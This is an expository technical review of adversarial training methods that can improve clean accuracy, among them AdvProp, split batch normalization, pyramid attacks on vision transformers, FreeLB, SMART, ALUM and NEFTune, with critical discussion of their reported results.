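In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied a classification problem in which more data can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. The problem is easy to solve by hand when there is only one feature. Labels are +1 or −1, and the feature times the label follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model multiplies the feature by a weight between −W and W, and the loss is minus the label times the model's output.

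Let m be the average of label times feature over the n training examples. Under an attack with budget ε, the loss is lowest at

$$\hat w = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } m > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } -\epsilon \le m \le \epsilon \\ -W & \text{if } m < -\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

The best weight for clean inputs is always W. As n grows, m approaches μ. More data therefore move the model's weight toward W if the budget is smaller than μ, and toward 0 if the budget is larger, in which case the model ends up ignoring a useful feature.

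When μ = 1, σ = 2 and the budget is 1.2, m is often above 1.2 by chance with 4 training examples, and the average weight is 41% of W. It falls to 16% with 100 examples and to 2% with 400. This is how adversarial training is meant to work, since the attack can more than cancel the feature's average signal. The extra data only make it more certain that the feature is not robust. If photographs contain many such features, as the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest, more data alone will not remove the whole drop in clean accuracy.

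Min and colleagues also describe a middle range of budgets, just below μ, in which more data first help, then hurt, then help again. This does not follow from the problem as they define it. For any budget below μ, each additional example makes it more likely that m exceeds ε and less likely that it falls below −ε, so the expected clean loss can only decrease. This objection does not apply to the results for small and large budgets. The paper also proves that more data always hurt under a strong enough attack in a second, highly simplified problem, which counts classification errors instead of using a linear loss. Its experiments use simulated data rather than photographs.

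### Images that adversarial training cannot use

The number of training images is not the whole story, because some images are much less useful in adversarial training than in standard training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest:

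| Training images | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

Models trained with standard training learned about as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but adversarially trained models learned very little from the hard ones, and their robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing.

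Adversarial training fits the hard images when the rest of the data set is present, but largely by memorising them individually. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached close to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest. A network trained without those 5,000 scored about 0% on them under attack. Leaving out the 5,000 easiest images made much less difference to accuracy on those images.

Memorised images still affect clean accuracy. Adversarial training on the full training set gave 87.2% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. Removing the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the set, lowered clean accuracy to 84.7% and raised robust accuracy to 53.4%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.3% and lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Estimates of how much data adversarial training needs may therefore depend heavily on which images are added.

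Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a variant of a problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues. They assume that hard images contain only non-robust features and a feature that is reliable for the training images but not for new ones. Under this assumption, they prove that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy and can either raise or lower clean accuracy. The assumption contains much of the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

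Discarding the hard images would waste any useful information they contain, so Lee and colleagues softened the labels instead. Label smoothing replaces a label such as "100% cat" with, say, "90% cat" and divides the rest among the other classes. Their method smooths the labels of harder images more. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 87%. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 63.3%. Smoothing all the labels equally raised it to 62.4%, so most of that gain did not depend on identifying the hard images.

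## AdvProp: adversarial images that raised ImageNet accuracy

In 2019, researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.9 points by training on both clean and adversarial images. Their method, AdvProp (short for "adversarial propagation"), uses a mixed loss but gives each kind of image its own batch normalization layers. A study of robustness by two of the same researchers most clearly shows why the layers are separate.

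### Mixed training with fewer and fewer clean images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, on ImageNet. They began with the mixed loss and equal weights. The training attack was 30-step PGD with a budget of 16, which pushed each image towards a wrong class picked at random. In further runs they kept all the adversarial images and removed some or all of the clean ones:

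| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Standard training gave 78.9%, so adding adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the clean images lowered it by another 15.7. Of those 15.7 points, 11.6 came from removing the last 40% of the clean images.

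The robustness figures depend heavily on the number of attack steps. Against 10 steps of PGD, the network trained on both kinds of image did slightly better than the one trained only on adversarial images, but it did far worse against 2,000 steps.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, or domains, and that batch normalization works badly when it computes a single mean and variance for both.

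Suppose a feature has variance 1 for both kinds of image, but its mean is 0 for clean images and 2 for adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the overall mean is 1 and the variance is 2. After normalization, the clean images are centred at −0.71 and the adversarial ones at +0.71, each with variance 0.5, so the later layers have to process inputs with two different means. If the layer had normalized each group separately, both would have mean 0 and variance 1.

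Split batch normalization avoids this by using separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images while sharing all the other weights. With the clean layers used at test time, Xie and Yuille's network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, 0.4 points more than standard training. With the adversarial layers, the same network had 64.4% clean accuracy and 38.3% accuracy against the 2,000-step attack. The same filters (the weights that detect patterns in the image) could therefore support either high clean accuracy or robustness, depending on the normalization.

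Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on adversarial images and fine-tuned its normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs, leaving the filters unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing 10.7 points of the 16.6-point gap with standard training. The filters had evidently kept much of the information needed to classify clean images, even though they had never been trained on one. When Xie and Yuille instead fine-tuned a standard network's normalization layers on adversarial images, the network scored 0% against the 2,000-step attack.

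### How AdvProp works

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, turned split normalization into a method for raising clean accuracy. They call the normalization layers for clean images the main layers and those for adversarial images the auxiliary layers. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Use PGD to make an adversarial version of each one, running the network with its auxiliary layers.
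3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

If θ stands for the shared weights, and a and b for the main and auxiliary normalization layers, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, a;\, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, b;\, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The shared weights learn from both kinds of image, while each set of normalization layers learns from only one. The auxiliary layers are not needed after training, and deleting them leaves a network of the same size and speed as one from standard training. Each update uses twice as many images as in standard training, half of them adversarial. Liu and colleagues later applied the same idea to batches of up to 96K.

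Xie and colleagues had first tried a simpler method, training on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then finishing on clean ones. This raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 84.8%, but lowered that of the smaller EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 81.5%. They suspected that the final phase overwrote some of what the network had learned from the adversarial images, so they trained on both kinds of image throughout.

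### Gains on ResNets

On ResNets, AdvProp raised clean accuracy at every depth, while ordinary mixed training, with a single set of normalization layers, lowered it. Both used five-step PGD with a budget of 4:

| Network | Standard training | Ordinary mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
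| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

The ResNet-50 gain of 0.4 points is about the size of the sampling error on ImageNet, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But all four comparisons showed gains, two of them twice that size, which is much harder to attribute to chance. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) also reproduced the ResNet-50 result independently of the original code, with a gain of 0.8 points.

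### Larger networks tolerate stronger attacks

Xie and colleagues ran most of their experiments on EfficientNets, a family of image networks ranging from B0, with 5.3 million weights, to the much larger B7. They varied the budget from 1 to 4, using one PGD step at a budget of 1 and five at a budget of 4. All the networks, including those with standard training, used AutoAugment, a fixed set of image alterations such as rotation and shearing.

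| Network | Standard training | AdvProp, budget 1 | AdvProp, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The stronger attack slightly lowered B0's accuracy and did not improve B1's or B2's, but it gave the best results for B6 and B7. Raising the budget to 6 brought B7 to 85.3%. A larger network, B8, went from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best ImageNet result at the time without extra training data.

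Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to capacity, as Mądry and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. They argue that a small network cannot fit the strong adversarial images without losing some accuracy on the clean ones. Overfitting would produce a similar pattern, since larger networks overfit more and so benefit more from a regularizer. Both explanations could be true, and these experiments do not distinguish between them.

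The gains for the smallest networks are doubtful. For each network, Xie and colleagues highlight the result from the attack that worked best, which they chose using the same validation images on which they report accuracy. For B0, the choice of attack shifts accuracy by 0.5 points, more than the gain of 0.3. For B7, every attack they tried beat standard training by at least 0.5 points, so choosing the best attack cannot explain that gain.

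AdvProp's gains also overlap with those from other ways of altering training images. Without AutoAugment, AdvProp raised B7's accuracy by 0.9 points, from 84.0% to 84.9%. AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points, and the two together added 1.2.

### Does the split matter?

Mixed training without separate normalization layers improved accuracy on the largest EfficientNet, B7, although under the two-domain hypothesis it should do harm. It brought B7 to 85.1%, 0.6 points above standard training and only 0.1 points below AdvProp. On B6 it was about 0.3 points above standard training and 0.3 points below AdvProp. On B0, however, it was well below standard training and 0.9 points below AdvProp.

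Separate layers made more difference on harder images. Xie and colleagues tested B7 on three other collections. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise, and is scored by error, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that networks misclassify unusually often. Stylized-ImageNet replaces each photograph's texture with a painting's but keeps the shapes.

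| EfficientNet-B7 | Standard | Ordinary mixed | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error score | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The adversarial images alone account for most of the gain on ordinary and stylized ImageNet photographs. The split accounts for about half of the gain on ImageNet-C and more than half on ImageNet-A.

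Earlier teams had found that mixed training lowered ImageNet accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that theirs did not because they used stronger networks and a smaller budget, 4 instead of 16. The smaller budget cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary mixed training with the same budget of 4 lowered the accuracy of all four ResNets. ResNet-152 lost 2.0 points in these experiments, but only 0.9 in Xie and Yuille's, where the budget was 16. Network design may not be the explanation either, because the EfficientNets also had a different optimiser and heavier augmentation than the ResNets.

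### Statistics, or scale and shift?

AdvProp duplicates both the batch statistics (mean and variance) and the learned parameters (scale and shift) of a batch normalization layer, but the two-domain hypothesis concerns only the statistics.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) separated the two parts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4 (*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*). When clean and adversarial images shared both parts, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared the mean and variance but had separate scales and shifts, clean and robust accuracy both matched those of a network with fully separate layers.

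Rebuffi and colleagues then replaced batch normalization with layer normalization and group normalization, which compute their statistics from one image at a time. Mixing distributions can't distort these statistics, so under the two-domain hypothesis shared layers should be harmless. Robustness collapsed anyway, and separate scales and shifts restored it. Xie and Yuille had reported the opposite for group normalization, with 39.0% accuracy against their 2,000-step attack. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own stronger attack, which pushed images towards any wrong class rather than one picked at random. Even in Xie and Yuille's experiment, removing the batch statistics did not protect clean accuracy, which was only 67.5% for the network with group normalization.

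The clearest figures on clean accuracy come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the mixed loss and a budget of 8, and separated one part of the normalization layers at a time:

| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Clean accuracy, clean layers | Clean accuracy, adversarial layers | AutoAttack, adversarial layers |
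|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Mean and variance | 89.2% | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| Scale and shift | 94.7% | 81.9% | 44.6% |
| Both | 94.9% | 82.8% | 46.2% |

Full separation recovered 6.8 points of clean accuracy. Separating only the scales and shifts recovered 6.6 points, while separating only the means and variances recovered 1.1. At this budget, either kind of separation was nearly as robust as full separation. At a budget of 16, separate scales and shifts still worked, but separate means and variances gave only 10.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.1% for full separation.

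Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the main evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the means and variances stored in the two sets of layers and found them very different. But the clean and adversarial images had also passed through separate scales and shifts in earlier layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both, the difference almost vanished. In a standard network, adversarial images changed the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size did. Yet noise of size 16 lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

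They propose that mixed training gives the network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, which conflict if every weight is shared. If so, any small set of separate weights should help. Giving clean and adversarial images separate final layers but shared normalization layers had a similar but weaker effect. At a budget of 16, clean accuracy was 91.4% with the clean final layer, compared with 94.2% for split normalization.

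The two-task account fits the evidence better than the two-domain account, but it is less specific because it does not predict how many separate weights a network needs or explain why B7 did well with none. Xie and Yuille's increase from 62.3% to 73% fits both accounts, because fine-tuning a normalization layer usually changes its scale and shift as well as its statistics.

### The clean layers are not robust

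After training, AdvProp uses the network with only its clean layers, which has little or no resistance to strong attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a budget of 8, split normalization with the clean layers gave 94.9% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. Switching to the adversarial layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 82.8%. AdvProp's gains therefore don't contradict the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues described, because the more accurate network is not robust.

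This does not matter to someone who only wants accuracy on ordinary photographs, but someone who wants accuracy on adversarial images too has to decide which layers to use before knowing whether an image is adversarial. The same difficulty limits TCN. Rebuffi and colleagues partly solve it by averaging the two sets of separate weights in a chosen proportion, which produces a single network with intermediate clean and robust accuracy.

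### Seven times the computation

AdvProp with a five-step attack needs about seven times as much computation as standard training. Creating each adversarial image takes five passes through the network, and training on that image and on the clean original takes one pass each. In general, a K-step attack multiplies the computation by K + 2. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the adversarial images.

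Mei and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by shortening AdvProp until it cost the same as standard training:

| Training | Epochs | Relative cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 105 | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 105 | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 105 | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 15 | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 35 | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6 |
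| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

With equal computation, AdvProp did much worse than standard training. This is a harsh test, however, because 15 epochs give the network only a seventh of the usual number of weight updates, which would hurt standard training too. Giving standard training seven times as much computation would be a more informative test. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) remark in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* that longer standard training did not improve their network, but they give no figures.

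The extra computation could also be used to train a larger network. EfficientNet-B6 with AdvProp reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the standard B7, and it needs about half as much computation per image. But training it with a five-step attack takes about three and a half times as much computation as training B7 in the standard way. AdvProp therefore makes more sense when the finished network will process a great many images than when training accounts for most of the computation.

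Training ResNet-50 with the one-step attack took less compute and gave higher accuracy than training it with the five-step attack. Small EfficientNets also did best with weak attacks.

Mei and colleagues designed Fast AdvProp to keep some of the benefit without increasing total training compute. It attacks only a fifth of the images in each batch. The attack takes a single step from a random starting point, and the pass that computes it also contributes to the weight update. Training runs for 87 epochs instead of 105 to offset the remaining extra computation.

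Reusing that pass at first caused a form of label leaking. The attack and the training step normalized the same images together, and information about the labels passed between images through the shared batch statistics. Training accuracy reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. Shuffling the images between processors before the training step fixed the problem and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

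With equal training compute, the final gains in clean accuracy were 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and none for ResNet-101, too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement on damaged photographs is more convincing, since the error score on ImageNet-C, which tests for this, fell by two to three points on all three networks.

### Vision transformers and pyramid attacks

AdvProp does not carry over directly to vision transformers (ViTs), because they use layer normalization and have no batch normalization layers to split. A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly combines information across patches.

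Herrmann and colleagues changed the attack instead. They reasoned that a pixel-by-pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object in the picture, whereas a change in brightness can be large and leave the object recognisable. Their pyramid attack therefore adds changes at three scales:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s} m_s\,\delta_s\Big), \qquad |\delta_s| \le 6.$$

All the pixels in a square of side s share one value of δ, and clipping keeps the result a valid image. The squares have sides of 32, 16 and 1 pixels, with multipliers m of 20, 10 and 1. On the 255 scale, the attack can shift each large square by up to 120, each medium square by up to 60 and each single pixel by up to 6. These changes are often easy to see, unlike those made by the usual attacks.

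Herrmann and colleagues trained on clean and adversarial images together, with every weight shared and a batch size of 4,096. The results on ImageNet, with an ordinary pixel attack for comparison, were:

| Network | Standard training | Pixel attack, budget 4 | Pyramid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.3% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| ResNet-50, split normalization | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% |

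MLP-Mixer is another patch-based network without batch normalization. Random changes with the same pyramid structure raised ViT-B/16's accuracy to only 80.1%, so most of the gain came from choosing the changes adversarially.

Adversarial training raised or lowered ViT-B/16's clean accuracy depending on how dropout and random layer skipping were applied. Standard training of this network uses both, but earlier methods turned them off for the adversarial images. When Herrmann and colleagues did the same, clean accuracy with the pyramid attack was 79.4%, below standard training. It reached 81.7% only when they dropped the same units and layers for the clean and adversarial versions of an image.

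Rebuffi and colleagues raised clean accuracy on the same architecture with an ordinary pixel attack. They gave clean and adversarial images separate "classification tokens", the lists of learned numbers that a ViT processes along with the image patches. This added 768 weights to a network of 86 million. Clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.6%, and their best version reached 83.8%. Their baseline was 2.7 points higher than Herrmann and colleagues', so a weakly trained baseline does not explain the gain. One-step attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than a point in this setting, but the budget was 4, whereas Mei and colleagues had succeeded with one step at a budget of 1.

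A smaller transformer gained much less once its training was well tuned. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-S/16 with a batch size of 1,024. They compared simple cropping and flipping with strong augmentation, which distorts images more heavily and blends some of them together. They also tested an attack that needs less compute because it learns one pyramid pattern for the whole data set.

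| Training | Hours | Simple augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7 | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| Pyramid attack, 1 step | 36.5 | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Pyramid attack, 3 steps | 61.8 | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Pyramid attack, 5 steps | 88.9 | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| One shared pattern | 26.6 | 74.6% | 80.3% |

The pyramid attack added as much as 1.9 points with simple augmentation, in a four-step run not shown in the table. With strong augmentation, the largest gain was 0.35 points. Strong augmentation alone added seven points and took no extra training time. Ordinary augmentation did much of what adversarial images did for this network, and did it better. These transformer experiments all date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how much newer networks with newer training recipes would gain.

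The shared pattern fooled the network much less often than attacks tailored to each image, yet it raised accuracy at least as much, so the gain evidently doesn't require a strong attack. Clean images were necessary, because without the clean loss the shared pattern lowered accuracy to 78.1%. The pyramid structure also mattered, since a shared pattern of independent pixels left accuracy slightly below standard training at every budget Chiang and colleagues report.

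They also checked whether adversarial training had led to flatter minima, which would link these gains to Keskar and colleagues' explanation for the poor results of large batches. Plots of the loss around the final weights showed that training with attacks tailored to each image led to a sharper minimum than standard training, although accuracy was higher. Training with the shared pattern left the sharpness about the same.

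## Adversarial perturbations in training on text and sound

By 2019, several teams had found that adversarial training raised language models' scores on clean text, whereas it usually lowers image models' scores on clean photographs. The best-known methods alter the numbers that a model uses to represent words, rather than the words themselves.

### Perturbing the embedding

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Replacing a word may change the meaning of the sentence and therefore its correct label. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) points out that only human readers can reliably check whether the meaning has changed. However, language models first turn each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these numbers can be changed by any amount.

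Someone typing into a language model cannot make such a change, because they choose only the words and the model looks up each word's stored embedding. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attack as "strictly stronger" than an attack on the text, but that is true only if the budget is large enough to move one word's embedding to another's. Two later methods, SMART and ALUM, let each number change by at most 0.00001, which is far too little. Perturbations this small are better understood as a regularizer than as a model of a real attack. They train the network to give steady answers at points around each training sentence that match no real sentence. Zhu and colleagues wanted this effect on accuracy and did not try to produce real adversarial examples.

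### FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues worked with BERT and RoBERTa, language models that had learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. Adapting such a pre-trained model to one task with labelled examples is called fine-tuning, and FreeLB changes only this stage. It uses an l2 budget for the whole sentence. Each weight update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of sentences and add a small random perturbation to their embeddings.
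2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the perturbation. One backward pass gives both.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, leaving the weights unchanged.
4. Move the perturbation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the budget.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 K times in all, then update the weights with the total.

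PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the end of the attack. FreeLB also uses the ones from along the way, so it minimises an average over K points:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where X is the sentence's embeddings and δ₀ to δ_{K−1} are the successive perturbations. With K = 3, an update takes about three times as much computation as in standard training.

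FreeLB stands for "free large-batch", because K perturbed copies of each sentence act like a batch K times as large. Since the copies come from the same sentences, FreeLB's results are not evidence about larger batches of different examples.

The first of FreeLB's K points is random rather than adversarial, and its typical size is about 58% of the perturbation budget. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 for the four largest tasks, so half of the training signal on those tasks came from randomly perturbed text. FreeLB doesn't train on unperturbed text, which makes it closer to pure adversarial training than to training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples.

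Dropout needed special handling, as it did in Herrmann and colleagues' work on vision transformers. If different units switch off at each step, the attack targets a slightly different network each time. Keeping the same units off throughout an update raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE, a task described below, from 87.1% to 88.1%. Standard fine-tuning reached 85.6%.

### Gains on GLUE

On the hidden test sets of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised RoBERTa-large's overall score from 88.5 to 88.8, with several models combined for each task.

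Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a smoothness term like the one in TRADES, but with the KL divergence taken in both directions. SMART also limits each weight update by penalising outputs that differ too much from those produced by a running average of earlier weights.

These are the development-set scores of both methods. They are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlations multiplied by 100:

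| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa-large, standard | RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | BERT-base, standard | BERT-base, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
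| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 63.5 | 71.2 |

Both methods helped most on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and on RTE, where it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE figures are noisy because the development set has only 277 sentence pairs. FreeLB's gain of 2.5 points amounts to about seven pairs, and repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of more than a point. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best budget, step size and number of steps for each task, apparently on the same development sets.

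SMART's results on RTE look weaker on the hidden test set. A single RoBERTa-large model with SMART scored 92.0% on the development set but 87.9% on the test set, slightly below the 88.2% of an ensemble with standard fine-tuning. Ensembles have an advantage over single models, so this does not prove that SMART had no effect.

Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on BERT-base with each part removed in turn. On RTE, accuracy was 70.8% without the adversarial term and 71.2% without the limit on updates, so either part alone gave nearly the whole gain of 7.7 points. RTE has so few examples that almost any good way of limiting overfitting may be enough. Training on several tasks at once, without perturbations, reached 79.1%. On MNLI, a much larger data set, the adversarial term alone gave 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain, and the limit on updates alone gave 0.3.

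The evidence that steadier outputs cause higher accuracy is mixed. Zhu and colleagues measured how far an attack on the embeddings could raise the loss around correctly classified examples. Models trained with FreeLB had the smallest typical increase on all three tasks tested. On CoLA, the increase for a PGD-trained model was about 20 times that for a standard one, yet the PGD-trained model scored higher. On MRPC, the FreeLB model was steadier than the standard model but half a point less accurate.

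### ALUM: perturbations during pre-training

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) moved the smoothness term into pre-training. Their method, ALUM, uses a one-step attack and compares the model's predictions for a missing word before and after the perturbation. They preferred this to comparing the perturbed prediction with the missing word itself, because several words may fit the same gap.

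They pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and used ALUM only in the second half. As a control, another model had 1.6 million standard steps, which took about as long. All the models then had the same standard fine-tuning:

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | ANLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
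| Standard, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 50.1 | 60.4 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension and scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Longer training explains about half of ALUM's gain on SQuAD 1.1 and about a third on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. The rest of the gain is good evidence for ALUM because it remains after controlling for training time, which few of the image studies did.

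The last two columns test one kind of robustness. ANLI contains sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence to each passage. ALUM improved results on both, but their texts are fixed, and a harder test would be an attack computed against the finished model, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers.

RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text than BERT, and another 100,000 steps of standard pre-training raised RoBERTa-large's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%. The same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that unlabelled text helps to reconcile accuracy with robustness, as unlabelled images did in robust self-training, but they did not test this.

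### Does the noise need to be adversarial?

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, left out the attack and added only random noise to the embeddings. They drew a random value between −1 and 1 for every number and multiplied it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}},$$

where L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), d the length of each embedding and α a constant between 5 and 15. With α = 5, 100 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, no number changes by more than 0.008. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, every noisy embedding was still closer to its own token than to any other.

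The noise had a large effect on chat. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers. They then used GPT-4 to choose between the fine-tuned model's answers and those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. The fine-tuned model's win rate rose from 29.8% without the noise to 64.7% with it. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise seems to have changed how the model answered more than its knowledge.

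Some of that gain reflects longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. The average length rose from 375 to 1,062 characters. In a similar experiment with the older LLaMA-1, noise raised the win rate from 32.4% to 62.0%. Asking the standard model for a "long and comprehensive" answer raised it to 48.0%, about half the gain, and forcing it to match the noise-trained model's length gave only 38.6%. Using GPT-4 as the judge may also have exaggerated the difference. When the researchers compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, they preferred the noise-trained model in 75% of the pairs that were not ties. In a similar comparison judged by GPT-4, its win score was 93%.

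Jain and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations directly by fine-tuning LLaMA-1-7B on a harder set of instructions, with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% with standard training, 63.5% with adversarial perturbations (FreeLB) and 67.5% with random noise. FreeLB's gain is smaller than the sampling error on 805 instructions, even though they had tuned its settings.

In this case the adversarial direction added nothing, unlike in the early experiments on digits and the pyramid attacks on vision transformers. The GLUE experiments with FreeLB and SMART did not include a comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of those gains required adversarial perturbations. FreeLB's training signal is partly random, which makes it more plausible that random noise could account for some of its gains.

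### Bird sounds

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, found that adversarial training raised both clean and robust scores. They trained networks on recordings that usually feature a single bird and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. This difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift.

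The inputs were spectrograms, images that show how loud each pitch is over time. ConvNeXt is a convolutional image network. AudioProtoPNet uses the same backbone but classifies a sound by comparing parts of it with learned examples of each species. Heinrich and colleagues tried two one-step attacks on the spectrograms during training. The output-space attack raises the classification loss, and the embedding-space attack changes the network's internal representation as much as possible. The training loss combined a term for clean sounds with a TRADES-style consistency term. Training also perturbed each layer's weights by up to 0.5% of their size.

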